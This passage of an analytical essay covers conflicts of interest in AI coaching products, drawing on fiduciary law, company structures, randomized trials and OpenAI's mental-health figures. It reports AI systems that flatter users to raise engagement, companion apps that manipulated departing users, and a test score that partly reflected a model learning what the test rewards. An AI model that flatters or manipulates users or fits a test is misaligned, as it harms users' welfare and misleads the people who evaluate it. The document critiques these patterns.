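Candour requires the company to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, both at the start and when something important changes. A coach shouldn't promise to always be there if the company may discontinue it next year. Lange cites a study of Replika, a companion app, in which the share of users' forum posts about mental health rose roughly fivefold after an undisclosed update changed how the companions behaved. He wants companies to tell users about such changes in advance, explain the reasons, and give them time to adjust.

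Good faith concerns the grounds on which a company changes its product, and Lange's account of it can count against making an assistant less flattering. He imagines a developer that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this is better for them. The developer expects to lose engagement and announces the change in advance. It meets its duties of loyalty, care and candour, but Lange still thinks it acts wrongly if it imposes the change on existing users, because they never authorised it to decide what is good for them.

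OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with a less validating model shows the difficulty. A company could be disloyal if it kept a flattering model to increase engagement, and act in bad faith if it removed the model for users' own good. Lange allows changes made to comply with the law or to protect children and third parties. For other changes, he asks for stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose. But that setting would leave the decision to people who like flattery and often can't see how it affects them. A better answer may be that users can't reasonably expect a company to keep flattery that resulted from its own conflict of interest. Removing it would then correct a breach of loyalty rather than impose a view of how people should live.

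The four duties do little to protect people around the user. A lawyer's loyalty to a client does not protect the client's opponent, and a coach loyal to a man quarrelling with his brother owes the brother very little.

### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

According to Lange, a company with a conflict of interest must eliminate it if possible. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, which means keeping it from influencing decisions that affect users. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity.

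The company in the example could easily drop the engineers' bonus. Brokers must already eliminate bonuses based on sales of particular securities within a limited period, according to the SEC's *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Conflicts of Interest*. Dropping the engineers' bonus would remove their personal interest in flattery but not the company's. In the earlier subscription example, the same rise in renewals made each subscriber worth $162.50 instead of $150. The engineers' managers would still know this when deciding whom to promote.

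To eliminate the company's own conflict, it would need another source of revenue, such as payment by result. Otherwise it has to neutralise the conflict. Lange proposes four measures:

- Separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the coach behaves.
- Have independent reviewers examine the training and tests.
- Record the reasons for each decision that affects users.
- Make identifiable people answerable for those decisions.

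With these in place, the behaviour team would judge the agreeable version without seeing the renewal figures, and an outsider could later check why the team approved the release.

Lange doubts that this is enough when the company trains the model itself on engagement. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so she can in principle set it aside. Training a model on renewals builds the conflict into how it writes every reply, leaving no separate judgment to fall back on. If engineers can't separate the conflict from the advice, the company must cease. On the least drastic reading, this means it should stop using renewals to train or select models, not close the coach. A company can do that today, although using satisfaction ratings instead may bring back some of the same flattery.

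### Serving users and shareholders

The idea that technology companies owe their users loyalty is older than ChatGPT. Balkin (2016), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, proposed treating many online services as "information fiduciaries". Patients and clients trust doctors and lawyers with private information because they lack the skill to check the professionals' work. Balkin argued that online companies similarly encourage trust while keeping their operations secret, so they should owe users special duties in how they use what people tell them. He hoped these duties would let governments protect privacy without violating the constitutional right to free speech.

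Balkin expected these duties, which centre on information, to be more limited than a doctor's. A coach could keep all the bookkeeper's secrets and still flatter her into staying in a bad job. Lange's proposal also covers the advice, but applies only to products that people use over long periods.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, made the best-known case against Balkin. Their main example was Facebook, whose directors already owe duties to its shareholders. What is good for users is often bad for shareholders. A less addictive site, for example, would probably earn less. Doctors and lawyers usually don't have shareholders to satisfy. Khan and Pozen concluded that Facebook would have to weaken its duty to users until that duty no longer threatened profits. They also feared that lawmakers who adopted this weak duty would feel less need for stronger measures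 against powerful companies.

Tuch (2020) replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that the duty to shareholders and the duty to users fall on different parties. Under the law of Delaware, where Facebook is incorporated, directors owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Balkin's proposal would place the duty to users on the corporation itself. Directors must pursue profit within the law, and they can be personally liable if they knowingly cause the company to break it. So if the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to ensure that the company complied, even at some cost to shareholders.

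Large financial firms such as Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already owe fiduciary duties to some of their customers, while their directors owe duties to shareholders. Goldman managed the stock market flotation of eToys, an online toy shop that later went bankrupt and sued the bank over it. The court held that Goldman could owe eToys a fiduciary duty. Tuch notes that neither the court nor Goldman suggested that the directors' duties to shareholders ruled this out, although the argument might have helped the bank.

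This answers the legal objection convincingly but the practical one less well, because a company that profits from disloyalty will look for ways around the duty. Tuch responds that any regulation faces this problem and that self-interest is often the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty. He also accepts that a strict duty might force companies to change how they make money, which he thinks could be desirable.

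His defence leaves a large gap, however, because fiduciary law usually lets clients consent to a conflict of interest, and most people click "I agree" without reading. A duty that a company can escape this way would change little, so the rules about consent may matter more than the dispute about shareholders.

Some of Khan and Pozen's points also apply less to coaching than to Facebook. They note that Facebook provides a communications network rather than expert judgment, and that only advertisers pay it. A coaching AI offers individual advice, and its users often pay for it. A subscription company still profits when users stay too long, but it could treat them loyally without abandoning its whole business.

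Without a law of this kind, Khan and Pozen's description is more accurate. In a 2024 opinion in a case against Meta's directors, the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster wrote that directors owe their duties to the corporation and its own stockholders. They may still choose to protect users because they think it will pay in the long run, but they owe users no duty that users could enforce.

### Disclosing the conflict

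Erickson proposes designing chatbots to be loyal to their users. He argues that a company takes on responsibilities like a fiduciary's when it makes a conversational AI seem understanding and competent to advise. The AI could still aim for engagement, but it would have to put the user's interests first. The company would have to remove any conflict of interest the AI had or have the AI disclose it. If the conflict were harmful enough, the AI might decline to answer and explain why.

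He suggests deciding what to disclose by asking whether a reasonable person would consider the AI compromised by its owners, its finances or political pressure. A notice could appear at the top of a reply. For example, if payday lenders fund the company, the AI should mention this when someone asks about small-business loans.

The test is harder to apply to retention, because a human coach also earns more when clients return and nobody expects her to announce it at every session. But a reasonable person would probably want to know that a company had trained its AI coach on which replies kept people paying. The notice would have to be specific if it followed the SEC's standard for financial advisers, who cannot say that they "may" have a conflict when they actually have one. By that standard, "commercial considerations may affect some responses" would fail, while "we trained this coach partly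 on whether users renewed" might pass.

Even a clear notice may not help much. Lange points out that people forget a warning they saw when they signed up, or assume it doesn't apply to the reply in front of them. A more useful notice would give the size of the bias, so that users could allow for it in the way Conlon and Schwardmann describe. But a company that knew the size well enough to disclose it could correct the advice instead.

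American financial regulators don't treat disclosure as sufficient either. Under the SEC's interpretation, a conflict isn't in itself a breach if the adviser discloses it and the client gives informed consent, but the adviser must still act in the client's best interest. An adviser also can't rely on a client's consent if he should realise the client hasn't understood. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019) requires brokers to reduce or remove some conflicts, not just disclose them.

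Erickson recognises that disclosure could make people trust an AI less, but suggests that candour might earn more trust in the long run. His paper is a proposal and doesn't test this. He also doesn't want a fiduciary AI to be overbearing. If someone asks which vape to buy, it could explain the risks and still answer.

### Company structures

A company can also change who controls it or what its directors must consider. In Delaware, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated social purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI turned its main business into one in October 2025.

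This form gives directors more freedom to accept lower profits for users' sake, but it doesn't give them a fiduciary duty to users. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. A stated purpose may also be too broad to guide decisions about coaching. A company whose purpose is to benefit humanity could easily persuade itself that making its coach more popular serves that purpose by helping more people.

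There is very little evidence on whether being a public benefit corporation leads a company to build AI that gives better advice. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps, only Flourish, which was made by a public benefit corporation, never manipulated departing users. But its focus on mental wellness could explain the result just as well.

An independent board has more direct power if it can dismiss managers or stop a release, but OpenAI's history shows that this power can be weaker than it looks. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. A board that blocked a popular coach could face similar resistance from employees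 and investors with money at stake, although the OpenAI dispute wasn't about personal advice.

A safety board also has to look for the right problem. In September 2024, OpenAI gave a committee of its board authority to delay releases over safety concerns. Seven months later, the company still released its flattering update. It had no launch test for sycophancy, so a committee reviewing the usual safety results would have found no reason to object.

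Separating safety decisions from growth targets would address the conflict more directly than changing the company's legal form. Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on renewals would decide whether the coach behaved well enough to be released, and managers responsible for growth couldn't overrule them. At the time of OpenAI's "Code Orange" message, the head of ChatGPT was responsible for both the safer model and the target of more daily users.

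Lange recommends separation based on practice in other professions, and hasn't tested it in an AI company. The records he wants companies to keep would make a test possible. A reviewer could find the versions of a coach that raised renewals but did worse on measures of users' welfare, and count how many the company released. If it released nearly all of them, the separation would have no practical effect.

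## Product design and measurement that reward helping the user

Unless a company has found out how its users fared, a reviewer can't check whether it releases versions that serve them. The company's ordinary records stop when a user closes the app. To learn what happened next, it has to ask users later, have experts judge the advice, or compare groups of users who received different versions.

### Ways to observe benefit

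The simplest change is to delay the rating. The company could ask the bookkeeper three weeks after a conversation whether she is glad she had it. Delay made a large difference in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that trained two versions of a small language model as shopping assistants. One was trained on ratings given straight after a conversation, and the other on ratings given once the rater knew how the purchase had turned out. Then 200 people tried the assistants in a simulated shop.

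At first, people rated the two versions about equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the other. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the first version's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. In one example, a model trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had the screen resolution he needed, though neither did.

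During training, Liang and colleagues had a language model predict what the customer would do and what would follow, and then rate the conversation, instead of waiting for real purchases. This takes few resources, and the assistant can't earn a better score just by raising the customer's hopes. But the simulator could look up a product's resolution in a table, and it would have much less information for predicting whether the bookkeeper would be happier without her husband.

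A company can also ask users whether they followed the advice and what happened as a result. It needs both answers, because recording only whether users followed advice would reward the coach for being persuasive, whether or not the advice helped. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most people followed the AI's advice but had no lasting improvement in well-being compared with people who had discussed hobbies.

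Expert review is quicker because nobody has to wait for results. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, ranked four replies to each request, once for overall effectiveness and once for likely long-term benefit. Reddit users had written two of the replies, GPT-4o one and GPT-5 one, and the raters didn't know which was which. Both models' replies ranked above the top-voted human replies, by a wider margin on long-term benefit.

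These raters saw only single replies and predicted how helpful they would be, without observing the results. They also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on most measures, although they found GPT-5 slightly less sycophantic. Experienced advisers may therefore share some of users' preference for agreeable advice.

The most reliable way to measure whether a coaching product helps is to assign users to different versions at random and compare their outcomes. *Bloom* (2025), a study of an exercise-coaching app, shows why a comparison group is needed. People who used the app with a language model raised their average score on a standard activity questionnaire from about 415 to 750, a gain that would look impressive in an advertisement. But people who used the app without the language model improved slightly more, from about 548 to 894.

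### Two versions of a coach

Suppose a company has built two versions of a job-search coach. Version A is encouraging and agrees with most of what users tell it. Version B questions their plans and asks them to commit to a few applications each week. The company randomly assigns 1,000 new users to each version, with these results:

| Measure | Version A | Version B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
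| Average rating on the same day, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | A |
| Still using the coach after three weeks | 60% | 52% | A |
| Had a job interview within three weeks | 20% | 30% | B |

A manager who chooses by ratings or retention will release version A, while one who chooses by how many users get interviews will release version B. With A, 100 fewer of every 1,000 users get an interview.

Interviews are a noisier measure than they look. If p is the share of users who got an interview and n is the number of users in each group, the standard error of the difference is

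√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n)

With 1,000 users per version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true advantage for B of roughly 6 to 14 points. With 100 users per version, the range would be −2 to 22 points, and a small company couldn't be sure that B was better. The company should also choose its main measure before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that wants to release A can pick a measure on which A does better.

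In practice, the company wouldn't know how every job search had gone. Suppose it sends a survey through the app after three weeks, and 400 people in each group answer:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an interview who answered | 120 of 200 | 90 of 300 |
| People without an interview who answered | 280 of 800 | 310 of 700 |
| Interview rate among those who answered | 30% | 22.5% |

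Version A now appears to produce better results because many of B's successful users have stopped opening the app and never see the survey. The response rate is 40% in both groups, so comparing response rates would not reveal this bias. From the survey alone, the company can tell only that the true interview rate is between 12% and 72% for A and between 9% and 69% for B, depending on how many of the users who didn't respond got interviews.

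The company could correct much of this by phoning a random sample of those who didn't answer. If it reached 60 people from each group and they were typical, it would hear of 8 interviews among A's users and 21 among B's. Scaling these up to all 600 missing people in each group adds 80 interviews for A and 210 for B, which brings the totals back to 200 and 300.

Self-reports can also favour A. A user whom A has praised every day may say she is making good progress without having sent an application, while a user of B who has just learned what is wrong with her CV may say she isn't, even after two interviews. Asking people how many interviews they have had is safer than asking how they think things are going.

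### What real trials have found

A trial of an AI career coach called Leon found a similar split between satisfaction and results. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set goals with Leon, with a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no help. That day, Leon users were clearly more willing to recommend the experience than questionnaire users.

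Two weeks later, Leon's users rated their progress at 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.34 for the questionnaire group and 3.02 for people who received no help. Leon's lead over no help was statistically significant, but its lead over the questionnaire was not. A company that compared the two by same-day satisfaction would have easily chosen Leon, even though the questionnaire may have worked almost as well.

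The final analysis covered only 323 of the 517 people, because the rest had dropped out or failed attention checks. Leon's users also felt more accountable to someone for their goals. That may have made them work harder, as Schimpf and colleagues suggest, but it could also have made them reluctant to admit it if they hadn't.

In nutrition, people's preferences for an AI's wording were a poor guide to results. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers preferred a diet chatbot's messages reworded by a language model to the originals about 65% of the time. But when 81 people used one of three versions of the chatbot for seven weeks, neither the rewording nor an added counselling feature had a consistent effect on their diet, mood or engagement. The study used small language models from 2024, so a current model might do better.

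A company that collects results like these could also use them in training. *Position* proposes three ways to do this, from cheapest to most expensive. The company could score single replies for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's side. It could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user. Or it could compare whole conversations by what users reported weeks later. The first two need regular checks against real outcomes, or the company will just be replacing one proxy with another.

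### Design choices and their likely cost

Some experimental evidence supports candid disagreement. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot called overit that questions people's beliefs about a breakup, such as the belief that it proves they aren't good enough. They randomly assigned 254 adults to either a single conversation of about 20 minutes with overit or surveys alone. A language model told to both comfort and challenge people tends to only comfort them, so the researchers used a separate call to the model to check whether overit had challenged a belief.

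After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group. After about five weeks, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, so the chatbot's advantage had shrunk by more than half. About a third of participants didn't complete the one-week survey. The control group had no conversation, so the trial can't show whether people benefited from being challenged or just from talking about the breakup.

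A company may lose some customers if its coach is candid, as the lower ratings for Naveed and Fain's "objective" chatbot suggest. But a coach can disagree with people warmly, and warmth appears to be good for business. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, gave 9,586 new users of an assistant called Agnes AI either a warm or a businesslike version of the same model for 18 days. Users of the warm version had 8.1% more sessions and exchanged 24.2% more messages than users of the businesslike one.

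Some of that loss would save money, since every exchange uses computing power. In their first session, people who had come to socialise talked more with the warm version but didn't get significantly more done. The experiment didn't measure whether either version left people better off.

*Position* proposes an optional "coach" mode in which the AI challenges users, briefly explains why in terms of their own goals, and lets them overrule it. This would cost a company little because users who didn't turn it on would keep the usual assistant. But the people who most enjoy agreement are probably the least likely to turn it on. Nobody appears to have compared such a mode with an ordinary assistant over months.

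Agreed goals with an end date have only been partly tested. Leon's users set goals for the following month, but Schimpf and colleagues didn't test what happens if the coaching stops when users meet their goals. A company that stopped coaching at that point would give up later renewals, but it could recover some of the money by selling a complete eight-week programme at a fixed price instead of charging by the month.

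Natural stopping points are easy to build. Overit ends with a closing message after at most 18 turns, although the trial didn't compare it with a version that let people keep talking. Letting people leave may cost companies little. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, even the most effective hook gained only three or four extra messages, which earn a subscription business nothing directly. OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions, but its October 2025 account gives no figures on whether people take one.

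Referring users to other people can cost a company more. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes OpenAI's plans to make emergency services and expert help easier to reach and to let users add trusted contacts. A general assistant loses little business by sending someone in crisis to a helpline, but a career-coaching app may permanently lose a user it sends to a human careers adviser. To find out whether referrals work, a company would have to ask users whether they contacted anyone and whether it helped.

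Limits on very long conversations are still mostly proposals. *Position* suggests watching for patterns such as lost sleep, repeated requests for reassurance or growing certainty based on weak evidence. The AI would then slow the conversation down, point out the pattern and, if necessary, suggest outside help. A fixed limit would be simpler, but it would annoy a programmer five hours into a project and could cut off someone in distress. Applying it only to personal conversations would disrupt less of a general assistant's use, since Anthropic found that only about 6% of conversations with Claude asked for personal guidance.

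### Warning people before they act

People sometimes regret decisions they would have changed after a night's sleep. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a self-described rough research note, describes "guardian angels" that would warn people before they did something they might seriously regret. The software would run alongside a person's email, messages and documents and look for signs of risk, including tiredness or distress. Depending on the danger, it might do nothing, ask a question or give an explicit warning. It would aim to help people make choices they still endorsed later.

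If the bookkeeper wrote an angry resignation email at midnight, the software might offer to hold it until morning or suggest a calmer version. Sharma and colleagues found people this could have helped, including some who sent messages drafted by Claude and "regretted it instantly". A coach that drafts such a message could offer the same delay.

The warnings would have to be very accurate. Suppose a user would regret five of every 1,000 emails she sends. If the software flags four of those but also flags 5% of the rest, about 50 of its 54 warnings will be wrong, and she will probably turn it off. Forethought acknowledges this problem and adds that the people who would gain most from an AI that helps them reflect may be among the least likely to use one. It suggests starting with customers who already want to prevent costly mistakes, such as financial firms. Those customers would pay for fewer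 mistakes, so the seller would have little reason to keep them talking.

### OpenAI's figures on distress

Companies can already measure some serious problems among their users. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates of the share of users affected in a given week:

- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
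- 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines in these areas. More than 170 clinicians had contributed, for example by writing ideal replies or grading real ones. The graders agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. This is an improvement, because it had released its flattering update in April 2025 without a test for emotional reliance.

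The size of the improvement is harder to judge. In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The October report said the update had cut poor replies about mental health by another 65%. Together, these reductions would mean about 74% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o (1 − 0.75 × 0.35). But clinicians who compared the updated model directly with GPT-4o found only 39% fewer. The figures come from different conversations and graders, so they needn't conflict, but outsiders can't tell how much of the gap those differences explain.

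OpenAI trains and grades the model with the same written guides, so when acceptable replies on its automated mental health test rose from 27% to 92%, the rise partly showed that the model had learned what the test rewards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* notes that these tests are new and may change. They also measure only ChatGPT's replies and don't track whether users slept, saw a doctor or recovered.

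A week after the October report, three former officials of American consumer protection agencies criticised it in a commentary published by Georgetown Law (2025). They wrote that OpenAI hadn't explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse, or what standards it used to define them. OpenAI also hadn't described its method in detail or promised regular updates, and it had warned that future figures might not be comparable with these. They asked how independent the clinicians were, and whether they could influence decisions when their advice conflicted with revenue.

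When a problem is rare, a small change in how it is defined can greatly change how common it seems. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier detects 630 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, for a total of about 1,630 people. If a small change to the definition doubles the false alarms, the total will rise to about 2,630, and distress will seem to have increased by 61% although nobody's health has changed. A change in the other direction could make a company appear to have solved part of the problem.

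OpenAI has a fair reason to revise its definitions, since early ones are likely to be crude. It could keep the figures comparable by applying the old and new definitions to the same month's conversations and publishing both results.

### What outsiders would need to see

A company can ignore outcome measurements that it keeps private. The maker of the job-search coach could release version A despite the interview results, and its customers would never learn that version B existed. The Georgetown commentary therefore calls for independent audits, ideally by government agencies, along with published complaint statistics and the names of the people who approve each release. It expresses doubt that companies will take these steps voluntarily when doing so conflicts with how they make money.

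To judge whether a coaching AI helps people, an auditor would need at least:

- the results for every version the company compared, including those it rejected
- the measures that training rewarded, and how much weight each received
- a random sample of users, drawn by the auditor, that includes people who had left
- complaints of harm, and what the company did about them

Shared benchmarks would let outsiders compare companies. The benchmarks would need to test every product on the same situations over many messages, with a simulated user who keeps pushing for agreement. *Position* recommends scoring how a product comforts a user separately from whether it endorses the user's beliefs, and repeating the tests after major updates. Whoever runs the benchmarks should keep some situations secret so that companies can't train on them.

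Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they used to classify Claude's conversations, so other companies could apply the same definitions to their own. The rates would still depend on who uses each product. The share of user-rated Claude conversations with signs of potential disempowerment rose during 2025, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models or the people giving ratings had changed. Companies would need to report such figures separately by subject and type of user.

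Published outcome data would have to state how many people the company followed and for how long, how many it lost track of, and what it compared them with. The data should appear on a fixed timetable, whether or not the results are favorable. In their paper on the lessons of social media, Li and colleagues add that researchers should specify which changes would count as harmful, and why. For a job-search coach, these might include users resigning without another job or seeing less of their friends.

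All this requires asking people about their private lives. *Position* proposes collecting as little information as possible, and only from users who agree. These volunteers may differ from other users, but if they agree before the company assigns them a version of the product, comparing the versions is still fair for people like them.

Publishing results could also make honesty profitable. An employer choosing a coach for its staff might pay more for version B if it could see that version B led to 50% more interviews than version A. As with payment by results, a company could improve its figures by recruiting people who would have found work anyway, so buyers should compare randomly assigned groups rather than rely on the success rate alone.
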